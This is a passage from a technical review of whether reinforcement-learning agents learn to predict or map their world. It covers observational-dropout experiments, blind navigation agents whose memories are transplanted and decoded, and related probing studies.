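All three solutions rely on the network receiving some information about the lamp at every step, which it does because a change in the light always changes s′, however large the disturbance. In a blackout the network receives no such information, so it cannot time a motor to the arrival of the light, and a neuron that separates slow signals from fast ones has nothing to separate.

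The two problems also require different predictions. To cancel the disturbance, the network would have to predict only the effect of its motors on its own sensors at that moment. To drive through a blackout, it would have to predict where it will be relative to the lamp several steps later. Garner and Egbert concede a similar point about their task. Philosophers Clark and Toribio call a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves absent or hypothetical things, or if it requires an agent to tell apart inputs that look almost the same. Garner and Egbert agree that their task is not representation-hungry, and count that as a finding because researchers had often assumed that coping with self-caused sensations was.

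Intermittent input lies in between. If a sensor flickers quickly and the world changes slowly, a neuron that averages over a few steps can bridge the gaps, much as the evolved robot saw through the wave. That could be enough for a task like Flickering Pong, but it would not get a Khepera through 100 steps and four turns without any sensor readings. The Khepera needed an internal process that kept running without sensor input, even if it was only a counter.

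Using the body to make prediction unnecessary does carry over to blackouts. A robot can place itself under a falling object before its sensors fail, or drive so that hitting a wall does little harm. Garner and Egbert describe a case from Beer and Williams (2015), in which a simulated robot had to remember a cue and compare it with a later one. The robot moved to a position that depended on the first cue, so its network didn't have to store anything. Its neurons retained the information only when the experimenters stopped it from moving during the first cue. An agent in a blackout test could use the same strategy if it has time to prepare, so the experimenter has to cut the sensors without warning or fix the agent's position until the blackout begins.

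## Agents trained with most of their observations withheld

People can predict much of what happens around them, although evolution selected their ancestors for surviving, not for predicting accurately. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) asked whether a neural network could likewise learn to predict as a side effect of earning reward. To make prediction useful, they withheld most of the agent's observations during training, a method they call observational dropout. They cite the racing car with flickering sensors as a similar experiment, but they were more interested in what the network learns about the world than in how well the agent performs.

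### A network that stands in for the world

The agent consists of two networks. The policy chooses an action from a single observation. The second network, M, takes an observation and an action, and produces a new observation in the same format. At every time step the environment moves on as usual, and a random draw determines what the policy receives:

xₜ = the real observation, with probability p

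xₜ = M(xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), with probability 1 − p

Here a is the agent's action and p is the peek probability. (The equation in the paper has its inequality the wrong way round, which would swap the two probabilities, but the text gives the rule as above.)

Suppose the agent sees the world at step 1 and not again until step 8. At step 2, M computes a substitute from the real observation at step 1 and the action the agent took then. From step 3 through step 7, M uses its own previous output in place of a real observation, so its errors can build up. At step 8, the real observation replaces M's output and the accumulated error disappears. This is equivalent to a Kalman gain of 1, which makes sense when observations contain no noise.

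When p is 10%, the agent misses an average of nine frames between peeks, and about one in eight blackouts lasts 20 frames or more.

The policy receives no signal indicating which observations are real. In two of the three experiments, it also has only ten hidden units and no memory, so any information the agent carries from one blind step to the next has to pass through M's output.

Freeman and colleagues trained both networks together on reward alone. In each round, they generated many slightly different versions of the pair, let each version play several episodes, and shifted the connection strengths towards the versions that scored best. The first experiment ran for 10,000 rounds, with 384 versions playing 16 episodes each. The procedure never compared M's output with the observation it replaced.

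M might still learn to predict, because the same policy has to act on both real and substitute observations. If the policy responds well to the true state of the world, that state is a good output for M. But M could also output something quite different, as long as it leads the policy to a good action and contains enough information for M to compute its next output. The blindfolded Khepera seems to have worked that way, with a step counter in place of sensor readings.

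### Swinging up a pole

In the first experiment, a pole hangs from a cart that can move left and right. The agent has to rock the cart until the pole swings upright, then slow the pole and keep it balanced. It earns reward for keeping the pole upright and the cart near the centre.

The agent still solved this task when it saw only 10% of the frames. At 5%, it succeeded about half the time. The trained policy also worked when it could see every frame.

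To find out what M had learned, Freeman and colleagues took it out of the agent and used it as a simulator. They trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside M, then ran that policy on the original cart-pole. They did this with ten separately trained versions of M for each peek probability.

The new policies did best when M came from an agent trained with p at about 3–5%. The better ones swung the pole up and balanced it briefly but did not fully solve the task. When M came from agents that had peeked often, fewer of the new policies worked. Freeman and colleagues argue that this is because an agent that sees most frames doesn't need M, so M never learns the dynamics.

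This transfer test is the paper's best evidence that M learned to predict. If M had produced a code that only its original policy could use, a new policy trained inside M would have learned to respond to that code and would probably have failed on real observations. Togelius's racing networks seem to have produced something closer to such a code, since they stopped working when he paired them with a different controller.

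M's dynamics were still visibly wrong in places. In one copy, the pole came to rest at a slant instead of upright. A policy trained in that copy could swing up the original pole, but the pole eventually fell. Freeman and colleagues suggest that M learned only the difficult part of the task. The policy depends on M much more during the swing than near the upright position, where it needs little more than an occasional real observation to keep the pole balanced, so errors in M there reduce reward only slightly.

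They also trained a network directly to predict the next observation, using recordings of another agent as it learned the task. With 120 hidden units, the same size as M, this explicit model produced worse policies than the best copies of M. M's advantage disappeared when they made the explicit model ten times wider. The models in the first comparison may not have been the same size, because the paper's appendix gives M only 30 hidden units.

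If M did win at equal size, the likely reason is that a small network can't learn everything, and reward directed M towards the parts of the dynamics that mattered. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) names the underlying problem, which is that engineers train a model to be accurate but then use it to earn reward, and the two goals can differ. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) says that prediction accuracy and control performance are often uncorrelated. It adds that optimising a policy against a model tends to lead the policy into situations where the model is too optimistic, so a model with good average accuracy can still fail badly. A mostly correct M could therefore have failed the transfer test because the new policy learned to exploit a few of M's errors.

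### A wrong model that gives a working controller

Freeman and colleagues show that a model can also pass the transfer test while being almost entirely wrong. They use an easier task, in which the pole starts nearly upright and the controller only has to keep it there.

For small tilts, a heavy cart and suitable units, the pole obeys

θ̈ = θ + u

where θ is the tilt, θ̈ is its acceleration and u is the push from the cart. With no push, a tilted pole accelerates further in the direction of its tilt, so it falls. A simple controller pushes against both the tilt and its rate of change:

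u = −k₁θ − k₂θ̇

Substituting this into the first equation gives

θ̈ = (1 − k₁)θ − k₂θ̇

The pole returns to upright whenever both coefficients are negative, that is, when k₁ > 1 and k₂ > 0. Infinitely many controllers satisfy these conditions.

A model with the sign of gravity reversed, θ̈ = −θ + u, predicts the wrong direction of movement for every pole released from rest, because in this model a tilted pole swings back by itself. An engineer who knew only this model might choose k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1. The pole then follows θ̈ = −3θ − θ̇ in the model and θ̈ = −θ − θ̇ in reality. Both are stable, so the controller works. A weaker controller with k₁ = 0.5 would also have worked in the model, but the real pole would have fallen.

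Freeman and colleagues went further and chose all four numbers in the model's matrix at random. They then looked for a controller that stabilised the random model and tried it on the real pole. Such controllers work often enough for a random search to find a solution efficiently. They conclude that a model can be useful as long as it is "wrong in the right way".

The controller in this example sees the real pole at every step, so the argument applies most directly to the transfer test, where the new policies could also see it. A policy trained in a model can succeed because almost any model is good enough for the task.

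That probably doesn't explain the swing-up results. The swing-up task is much less forgiving of a poor model, because no linear controller can solve it. The models from agents that peeked frequently are also a rough control. If nearly any model would do, these models should have produced working policies about as often as the others, but they did not. M had probably learned something about how the pole swings, though the transfer scores don't measure its accuracy.

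A recent experiment with language-model agents is consistent with the random-model argument. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes agents that practised predicting the next observation in text environments. When the researchers replaced the correct answers with observations from other situations, prediction accuracy was 15.3% to 61.6% lower than with correct answers, but the agents kept much of their improvement on the tasks. Some of the benefit of prediction training evidently came from something other than learning to predict.

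### Apples, fires and two directions of movement

The second experiment tested whether the design of M affects what it learns. The agent moves around a 12 by 12 grid that contains 30 apples and 30 fires. It sees a five by five square of cells. It gains points for reaching apples and loses them for reaching fires.

Most of the next view is easy to predict. If the agent moves right, everything it sees shifts one column to the left, and only the new column on the right requires a guess.

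Freeman and colleagues compared two versions of M. The fully connected version had 10,650 parameters and had to learn the shift separately for every cell. The convolutional version had 1,201, because it applied the same small rule to every cell in the view. The rule computed a cell's next content from its current content, its four neighbours and the agent's action. For a move to the right, it only had to copy the neighbour on the right.

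Agents with the convolutional M reliably scored higher, although the larger network could have represented a better predictor. Freeman and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, which means that a network's design makes some solutions easier to find than others. They found that the convolutional rule was much easier to find by random variation.

Even so, M did not learn the whole rule. A typical convolutional M, from an agent trained with a peek probability p of 75%, predicted the next view well when the agent moved down or right, but not up or left. Predicting those two directions well was enough for the agent to do well. This was also an easy test of prediction over time, because three quarters of blackouts at that p last a single step, so M rarely has to predict from its own output.

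The convolutional design caused at least one error. M failed to predict that an apple disappears after the agent eats it, because M processed every cell the same way and could not distinguish the agent's cell from the others.

The fully connected version's outputs had no recognisable relation to the next view, yet agents that used it scored almost as well as those with the convolutional version. Freeman and colleagues compare it to the memory of a recurrent network, which can hold useful information in a form people can't read. The policy in this experiment had more capacity to learn such a code, with hidden layers of 100 and 32 units instead of the ten units used elsewhere.

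Success during a blackout therefore does not imply accurate prediction, even in a setup that was meant to make prediction emerge.

### Driving with 70% of the frames missing

The third experiment used the car-racing game from Ha and Schmidhuber's work. A network trained beforehand compressed each frame, this time into 16 numbers. M, which had only ten hidden units, then had to produce the next 16 numbers from the current ones and the agent's action.

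The agent could still drive around the track when it missed 70% of the frames. Freeman and colleagues used a decoder to turn the 16 numbers back into images and see what M produced during blackouts. In an agent trained with p at 10%, M predicted small movements of the car relative to the road, and some upcoming curves. After many steps without a real frame, M predicted a turn that wasn't there, and the next real frame corrected the prediction. M also tended to ignore the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view or M had generated one itself.

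These are recognisable forecasts, unlike the Khepera's self-generated inputs. But Freeman and colleagues show them in only two example drives and don't measure how the error grows with the length of the blackout. Curves are also common on a racetrack, so M would sometimes predict one correctly by chance.

For a more quantitative test, Freeman and colleagues froze M and trained a new linear policy that received only the activity of M's ten hidden units. On average, this policy drove best when M came from agents trained with p at about 40%. Some of the policies averaged about 800 points, enough to get around the track with occasional mistakes. They take this to suggest that M learns more useful features when the agent has to rely on it.

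However, features can be useful without being predictive. A reimplementation of Ha and Schmidhuber's agent scored 860 points with a recurrent network trained to predict the next frame, and 870 with one left at its random starting values. Its developers suggest that even a random recurrent network retains enough information about past frames, such as the car's speed, to drive well. *Convolutional Reservoir Computing for World Models* (2019) reports 864 points for a controller that used random, fixed visual features and no recurrent memory.

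Both of these agents' controllers received more than the ten numbers M provides, so the comparison isn't exact. A fairer one would use a random network with ten hidden units. Still, a score of 800 on this game is weak evidence that the features the controller used contain a forecast.

### Did the architecture force a model into existence?

Freeman and colleagues gave the agent some of the structure of a world model. They explain on a conference poster that they built M with the same input and output dimensions as the environment. M also receives the agent's action, and its output replaces the next observation. A sceptic could say that they designed a world model themselves and used training to set its parameters.

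Li and colleagues make a distinction that supports this objection. They write that "there is no mystery involved" when designers specify which module will hold the model and how it will learn. They are interested instead in agents that develop an internal picture of the world without such a module. By that standard, M is halfway between an explicit and an implicit world model, because its designers decided where it would be but did not train it to predict.

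The objection is only partly right, because including a component that could serve as a model does not guarantee that it will become one. In the grid world, the fully connected M had the same role in the agent as the convolutional one, but what it learned was unreadable. In the cart-pole task, M had the same role at every peek probability, but it became useful as a simulator mainly when the agent could rarely see. The need to act without observations therefore had an effect beyond that of the architecture alone.

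The NeurIPS reviews of *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) include nearly the opposite worry, that nothing in the design requires M to predict. One reviewer argues that a capable policy could learn to tell real observations from generated ones and then use M as ordinary memory, making the two networks effectively a single recurrent network. Freeman and colleagues accept that this can happen and say they usually kept the policy small enough to prevent it.

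Both points limit what the experiments can show about other agents. M produced recognisable forecasts when it had to output observations in the environment's format for a very small policy. An ordinary recurrent agent does not have these constraints. If it learns to predict, its forecasts could take any form, and its policy could be large enough to use them.

Risi and Stanley (2020), in *Deep Innovation Protection*, removed part of this pressure. They used Ha and Schmidhuber's design, but evolved its visual network, memory and controller together on reward alone. The agent had to dodge fireballs in a three-dimensional game, and it could see every frame. A plain genetic algorithm failed, probably because any change to the visual network or the memory disrupted the controller. Risi and Stanley therefore made selection favor agents with a recent change in either part, which gave the controller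 time to adapt. Their agents survived 824 steps on average, and the task counts as solved at 750.

The memory's average activity differed most from its usual level when a fireball was on course to hit the agent. The mere presence of a fireball did not change it. Risi and Stanley conclude that the agent had learned to predict hits without being rewarded for prediction.

That is possible, but the activity could also reflect the decision to dodge, or a learned response to a fireball that is straight ahead and growing. Risi and Stanley's agents could see throughout, but an experimenter could separate these explanations by hiding a fireball in mid-flight and checking whether the agent still dodged it at the right moment.

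*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) studies agents that have no separate component for modelling the world. Its method starts with an agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the reward that will follow each action, and infers the dynamics that would make those estimates consistent. In one experiment, the researchers extracted a model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to given positions. New policies trained only inside that model did nearly as well as possible on goals that involved velocity.

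This partly answers another NeurIPS reviewer, who asked whether a model that emerges from one task would help with a different one, such as driving around the track in the opposite direction. It also weakens the architectural objection, since information about the dynamics was present even though the agent had no module for it. But recovering that information required a separate procedure, and the agent may never use it to make predictions during a blackout.

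### Later agents that miss most of their frames

Few researchers have followed up on what agents learn when they train with missing observations. Most later work has aimed to make agents reliable. Even in that work, *MEMBOT* (2025), which adds a separate module to estimate the hidden state of the world, notes that few studies have focused mainly on sensor dropout.

Some of these agents do well without producing a substitute observation. In *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on recordings with frames removed at random. When a frame is missing, the agent receives the last one that arrived and the number of steps since then. It also has a record of its own recent actions. On one simulated walking task, its performance barely fell when it missed 80% of the frames, while ordinary agents scored close to zero once they missed more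 than 67%.

The agent might compute the robot's current position from these inputs, or it might learn directly which action usually comes next. The inputs are almost the same as those of the hypothetical corridor agent that stored its last observed cell and a step count. Raffin and colleagues' sine waves also did well at walking without any sensors, so high scores on that task are weak evidence of prediction.

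An agent can also follow an existing plan when observations are missing. The robot controller in *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) plans a long sequence of actions at the start, revises it when observations arrive, and otherwise continues with the actions already planned. It remained robust on simulated manipulation tasks as the share of missing observations rose from 35% to 70%. Making a good plan may require some knowledge of how the world will change, but following it while observations are missing requires no new prediction.

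*Acting from Belief, Looking When Needed* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent method most similar to observational dropout. It addresses why anyone would avoid training the model to predict, a question the reviewers left open. The paper's drone keeps an internal map of the obstacles around it. During training, each new observation entered the map with a probability of 20%, much like a peek probability. Unlike Freeman and colleagues, Yang and colleagues also compared the map with the obstacles' true positions at every step and trained the network to reduce the error.

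The drone reached its goal in 98% of simulated flights through a regular arrangement of obstacles and in 97% of flights through scenes with hidden passages. It took a new depth image at only about 1% of its decision steps, but the gaps between images were shorter when counted in map updates. The drone made ten decisions per second but updated its map only after moving three metres or turning by 60 degrees, and it had to take a new image after at most five updates without one. It also received measurements of its own movement throughout.

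The map was good at filling in obstacles the drone had not seen, but much of this ability came from regularity in the scenes. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy as the overlap between predicted and true obstacles, on a scale from 0 to 1. Learned completion of unseen areas raised accuracy by 0.361 in the regular scene, but by only 0.094 when they placed the same obstacles at random.

Accuracy mattered more for the drone than for Freeman and colleagues' agents. Yang and colleagues tried replacing their model with another learned model that was less accurate and overconfident about some of its mistakes. The drone took about as many images, but its success rate in the regular scene fell from 98% to 59%. The drone's planner treats the map as a description of the world and chooses a path through spaces marked as free. It cannot adapt to the map's errors, whereas a policy trained together with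 M can learn to act well on whatever M produces.

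## Navigation agents that never see

Yang and colleagues' drone needed few depth images, partly because it always received measurements of its own movement. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents that received only such measurements. These agents find their way through unfamiliar houses without a camera or sense of touch. The paper won one of four outstanding paper awards at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (Georgia Tech, 2023).

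The agents the paper calls blind still receive their exact position and heading, relative to where they started, at every step. When such an agent walks into a wall, its position stops changing, so it can work out that something is in the way. In the corridor example it would count as an agent with a sensor left running, so reaching the goal is little evidence that it could predict its position without that sensor.

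### Finding a point in an unfamiliar house

In the task, called PointGoal navigation, the agent has to reach a point whose coordinates it knows, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. The houses are digital copies of real buildings, 483 for training and 18 others for testing. The movements and readings are free of noise.

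The agent is a recurrent network with a memory of 3,072 numbers. During training it earned reward for shortening the walking distance to the goal, and a bonus for stopping there. Walking distance depends on where the walls are, so the reward carried some information about the layout of the training houses. In the test houses the agent received no reward and could learn the layout only by moving around.

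Wijmans and colleagues measured efficiency with a formula from Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*:

SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that reaches the goal in 16 metres when 10 would have been enough scores 10/16, or 62.5%, for that run. (The appendix of the blind-agent paper prints min in place of max, which would give every successful run a perfect score.)

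The blind agent reached the goal in 95.1% of runs, with an efficiency of 62.9%. Failed runs count as zero, so its average efficiency over successful runs was about 66%. An agent with a depth camera, trained on more houses, succeeded about as often (94.0%) but had an efficiency of 83.0%.

For another comparison, Wijmans and colleagues used an idealised version of the Bug algorithm, a classic method that needs only a position sensor. It heads straight for the goal, and when it hits a wall, it follows the wall until it gets past. They gave it the better direction to turn, left or right, at each wall. It always reached the goal, but its efficiency was only 46%.

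An agent could beat this algorithm without a map of the house, because training in hundreds of houses could have taught it better general rules, such as when to leave a wall. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) also points out that the efficiency measure ignores pausing and turning on the spot. An agent that feels its way around therefore doesn't lower its score when it bumps into something and stays where it was.

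### What a map would and would not predict

Wijmans and colleagues use "map" broadly, for any spatial representation that supports intelligent behaviour such as taking shortcuts. A map of fixed walls records where an agent can go, while a prediction of change estimates how things will differ later.

In an empty house, a map and a predictive world model are closely related, because only the agent's own position changes. An agent that had a map and knew how its actions moved it could compute where any sequence of actions would lead, including when a wall would stop it. That would be a predictive world model of the house. But an agent can also use a map without making such predictions, for instance by heading for the nearest opening it remembers. Even a perfect map of the walls would not be enough to predict where a person walking through the house will be in ten steps.

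### A thousand steps of memory

Wijmans and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its past by rebuilding its memory at every step from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal. This makes sense because a single observation contains the positions of the agent and the goal, but does not show that the agent has just failed to move.

Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, over which the agent walked 89 metres on average. The network had trained with its full memory, so limiting that memory afterwards may have caused part of the loss at smaller k. Wijmans and colleagues therefore trained agents with a fixed limit from the start. These did better than the original agent under the same limit, but even at 256 steps, the longest limit that was feasible to train, they did worse than an agent with unlimited memory.

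So the agent uses information from hundreds of steps back, but this test does not show what that information is. Building a map over a long walk requires a long memory, but so does following a long wall, because an agent that forgot which way it turned on reaching the wall could go back and forth indefinitely.

### Detecting walls without touching them

The agent has no collision sensor. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to read from the agent's memory whether its last action had led to a collision, and the probe was right 98% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. A probe that used only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers still reached 96%. When plotted, the values of those ten numbers formed four clusters: one for collisions, one for forward steps without a collision, and two for turns.

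Detecting a collision involves very little prediction. A free step forward always moves the agent 25 centimetres, so a shorter movement means it hit something. The network might compute the expected position and compare it with the actual one, or it might have learned a rule that a forward action with little movement means a wall. Either way, the probe detects a collision that has already happened.

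*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) found that collisions were hard to decode from the memories of sighted agents trained to search for objects. Those agents had no position readings to compare with their actions, and they could see many obstacles before reaching them.

The blind agent spent most of its time near walls, although its reward favoured short paths. Wijmans and colleagues suspected that it used the walls to find its way in unfamiliar houses. To check, they trained other agents, each in a single house with coordinates that stayed the same from run to run. These agents learned nearly perfect routes (99% efficiency) and did not follow walls, but in a new house they never reached the goal. They had stored the layout of one house in their connections during training, whereas the original agent has to gather what it needs during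 each run.

### Transplanting a memory

Wijmans and colleagues' best-known experiment resembles one from the 1970s, in which a researcher carried a chimpanzee around while showing it where food was hidden. Once released, the chimpanzee collected the food by a shorter route than the researcher had taken.

In the computer version, the first agent walks from the start to the goal. A second agent, also blind, then begins at the same start with the first agent's final memory as its initial memory, and has to reach the same goal. It has the same design, but the researchers trained it separately, in other houses, to navigate with such memories.

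The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, slightly above the sighted agent's. It rarely followed walls and skipped many of the first agent's detours. With the same transplanted memory, it did about as well going from the goal back to the start.

In one control, the second agent started with an empty memory. In the other, it received the memory of an untrained network with random connections, which the researchers had moved along the first agent's path. The two controls did about equally well, and the first agent's memory beat both by 13 points of efficiency and 4 points of success. An untrained network evidently does not retain the path in a form that helps a second agent, so the first agent had learned to do this.

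Those 13 points are a better estimate of what the memory contributed than the rise from 62.9% to 85.0%. The second agent repeated only journeys that the first had finished. On those journeys, the first agent's efficiency was about 66%, and a second agent with an empty memory scored about 72%. The paper doesn't explain this difference. It may arise because the second agent started out facing the way the first had faced when it arrived.

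### A map or a tidied route?

The transplant shows that the memory holds useful information about the house, but that information could be just a route with the detours removed. A list of the corners on the way to the goal would help a second agent travel in both directions, even if the memory contained nothing about the rest of the house.

To see how the second agent saved distance, the researchers marked the detours in 216 of the first agent's runs. About 62% of the runs had at least one detour, and the average detour was 8.2 metres long. They then measured the average distance from points on the first path to the second path, and from points on the second path to the first. If the second agent skips a detour, part of the first path lies far from the second, but the second path stays close to the first. The difference between the two averages was 0.52 with the real memory, and 0.21 and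 0.23 with the controls. The memory helped the second agent skip detours, as a route with the detours removed would.

A map should also allow shortcuts through places the first agent never visited. On runs where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path averaged 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first path, and 0.55 metres on the return trip. Wijmans and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory contains inferences about unvisited space, such as that a room can be crossed diagonally after the agent has walked along two of its sides.

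The distances are small, though. In a room of 3 by 4 metres, a diagonal crossing would be 0.86 metres on average from a path along two walls. An average of 0.32 metres over a whole route could mean that the second agent made a few such crossings, or that it cut most corners by a step or so, which takes little knowledge of the room.

### Giving an agent the wrong memory

Neither control tests what happens when a memory is detailed but false. The researchers could have given the second agent a memory from a different house, with the same start and goal coordinates. If the agent then turned where the other house had a doorway, the content of the memory must have been guiding it.

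*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) reports a later test of this kind on a different agent, which repeatedly has to find a key and take it to a door, and keeps a written summary of what it has learned. When the researchers replaced this summary with one from another task, the agent's next attempt went to the other task's key location far more often than it did with its own summary or an empty one. The agent also opened fewer doors over the rest of the task than one whose summary they had erased.

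*MemJev* (2026) reports that a robot's success rate fell to 36.6% when it received another episode's memory, but a memory that merely confused the robot could also have lowered its success, so the direction of the error matters. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) makes this argument in general terms. Its experiment replaced a robot's history with one from an episode that had the opposite target, then checked whether the robot went to that target. A control replaced the history with an identical copy, in case the replacement itself had an effect.

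A wrong-house test would show whether the second blind agent follows the layout in its memory. That agent is a kind of probe, because training taught it to extract whatever the memory contained. The test would show less about the first agent, which never had to repeat a journey and may have carried information it made little use of.

### Floor plans and forgotten detours

Wijmans and colleagues also tried to read a floor plan directly from the first agent's final memory. They trained a separate network, a decoder, to mark each grid cell within 2.5 metres of any place the agent had visited as free or blocked. They then measured the overlap between the predicted and true plans, which is the free area in both divided by the free area in either. If each plan has 40 free cells and 20 of these are in both, the overlap is 20/60, or 33%.

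The average overlap was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained network that had followed the same paths. When the agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, and was often right.

The second wall may have come from the decoder, which had trained on floor plans of other houses and could have learned that a long straight walk usually means a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues accept that predicting places the agent had not visited required knowledge of typical houses, and they call the agent's memory "necessary but not sufficient". A useful comparison would be a decoder given only a list of the places the agent had been. If it drew equally good plans, the memory would not need to contain more than the path. The untrained network is a weaker control because it may have lost most of the path by the end of the run.

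The memory did retain much of the path. Another decoder estimated where the agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when given a memory from a different run. This decoder was less accurate for positions on detours. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets detours because they no longer matter for reaching the goal.

This forgetting also offers a simple explanation for the second agent's shortcuts, as the researchers acknowledge. If the first agent's memory no longer contains a detour, the second agent doesn't have to work out that the detour can be skipped. A complete map would keep the dead ends, since an agent with a new goal would need to know about them. The forgetting therefore fits a memory organised around one journey better than a general map of the house.

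### Looking ahead, with and without a position sensor

To test whether the agent's memory also contains a forecast, Wijmans and colleagues trained the same kind of decoder to estimate where the agent would be some number of steps later. For ten steps ahead, these decoders did better than decoders given a memory from another run. Further ahead, their error in metres was no lower than that baseline's, and their error relative to the distance the agent covered was higher.

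The long-range errors were largest when the agent later turned back. Wijmans and colleagues argue that this is expected, since an agent that knew a path led to a dead end would not have taken it. This is reasonable, but it means the agent did not foresee the walls that forced it to turn back. The short-range success is not strong evidence of forecasting either, because the agent covers at most 2.5 metres in ten steps, and its heading and the direction of the goal already give a fair idea of where it will go.

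An agent's future position also depends on its own choices. A decoder could predict that position from the agent's plan to keep going straight, even if the network had no estimate of where the house's layout would let it move.

Wijmans and colleagues also ran a stronger test without position and heading readings, which they describe as using the agent's hidden state as a world model. They trained another second agent that received the first agent's memory and its own last action, with zeros in place of its position and heading. They also gave it extra reward for turning towards the shortest route. It often reached the goal when the walking distance was up to about 5 metres. The return trip was easier because the second agent began at the goal, facing the same way as the first agent on arrival, and could make progress by turning around and walking forward.

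This is the part of the study closest to a blackout. The agent had trained with zeros, so they were familiar, and it had to track its own position without correction. That is simple in free space, where every action has an exact effect and 5 metres is 20 steps forward. It is hard at a wall, because an agent that hits one without detecting the collision will count steps it never took, unless the transplanted memory includes the wall's location.

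The result suggests that the agent does some prediction of its own movement over short distances, but it could also come from a timed routine, in which the agent takes a direction and a length from the memory and then carries out the corresponding steps. A test to distinguish these could use routes on which the agent has to bump into a known wall, and check whether it allows for the lost steps. This would be better than holding the agent still for a few steps, which it has no way to notice. The paper also doesn't mention cutting off a separate signal that indicates when the agent is within half a metre of the goal. That signal could help the agent stop in the right place, but not get there.

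### Does poor sensing force maps to form?

Wijmans and colleagues got mixed results when they tried to decode floor plans from the memory of an agent with a depth camera, even though such an agent receives more information than a blind one. The overlap between decoded and actual floor plans was 40.1% for the trained agent and 42.9% for an untrained network. When accuracy on free cells and accuracy on blocked cells were averaged, the trained agent scored higher, with 61.8% against 53.1%.

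The two measures can disagree because a decoder can get a high overlap by guessing. If 43% of the cells are free, a decoder that marks every cell as free gets an overlap of 43%, but only 50% on the second measure. The untrained network's scores are close to those, so the second measure is probably more informative here. It suggests that the sighted agent's memory contains some information about the layout, but not much that the decoder could read.

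Wijmans and colleagues could not repeat the transplant with sighted agents because these already navigate so well that a second agent has little room to improve. They conjecture that maps form only when a task has no trivial solution. A sighted agent can walk towards a doorway it sees, so it doesn't have to remember where the doorway was, as a blind agent does. They add that a sighted agent might keep a sparser map, such as a list of places and the connections between them, and rely on vision for the details.

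The comparison is only suggestive, because the sighted agent also had a different network and trained on fewer houses, and its decoder was tested on different houses. A cleaner experiment would train many copies of the same network, each with worse vision than the last, and decode a map from each.

Dwivedi and colleagues' results fit the idea that sighted agents can do without a map. Their agents had a camera and readings of the distance and direction to the goal. Probes could decode from an agent's memory which nearby places it could reach, but they could often do the same with untrained networks. When the researchers disabled the 50 of 512 units most useful for this decoding, the agent navigated as well as before. Disabling only six units that carried the distance to the goal made its navigation drastically worse. Other units may have held copies of the information about reachable places,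 but the agent seems to have relied far more on information about where the goal was.

*Learning with a Mole* (2023) turns the conjecture into a training method. A sighted agent builds a memory as it moves, and a blind helper then has to navigate using that memory, so the memory must contain whatever the helper needs to plan a route.

The paths that agents take are another kind of evidence. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) compares an agent that has sparse input with a recurrent agent that has detailed vision. The agent with sparse input came to approach the reward along a few habitual paths, and the recurrent agent did so less. The paper suggests that the recurrent agent was searching by sight, because it could tell from the view where the goal was. However, the two agents also had different kinds of memory,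 so vision may not have been the only cause of the difference.

Agents with limited sight also seem to learn to represent direction and distance. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a recurrent agent in 10-by-10-cell mazes where it could see only a 3-by-3 square. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes. After each success, the researchers returned it to the start without clearing its memory, and its routes became shorter with practice. Its internal activity varied smoothly with direction and distance. When they disturbed the parts of that activity most closely related to its paths, its routes became twice as long and its success rate halved.

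Li and Liu interpret this as an embodied world model. The disturbance shows that the agent needed that activity, but it would have disrupted a remembered route just as easily. Activity that corresponds closely to an agent's path may also reflect the agent's next actions and contain little information about the maze.

### When the agent has to track its own position

Wijmans and colleagues' agent never had to work out where it was, which may have made a map much easier to learn. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, 2025) studied recurrent agents that search for food and water in arenas of up to 96 by 96 cells but see only a 9 by 11 window around them. The agents explored in widening loops, then returned to good places by direct routes. The researchers also trained the network to estimate its own position. When they left this training out, the network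 could not estimate its position well, and the agents did worse in large arenas. Reward alone may therefore be too weak a signal to teach an agent to keep track of its position over long distances.

Agents may need more than a reliable sense of position to use shortcuts. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), units that respond to particular locations appeared early in training, along with basic navigation, and stopped changing before the agents had fully developed their strategies for using a shortcut.

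Engineers who build navigation robots have also found limits in ordinary recurrent memory. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that networks trained directly on navigation struggle to build efficient spatial maps, and proposes a modified recurrent unit. *Visual Navigation Transformer with Pose Attention* (2026) instead proposes storing each observation by the place where the agent made it. These results make it less likely that a detailed map forms whenever a recurrent network learns to navigate. They don't contradict the transplant experiment, because a memory can contain a usable route and still be a poor map. Later experimenters have looked for a detailed map in a real robot by erasing its memory and by probing what the memory contains.

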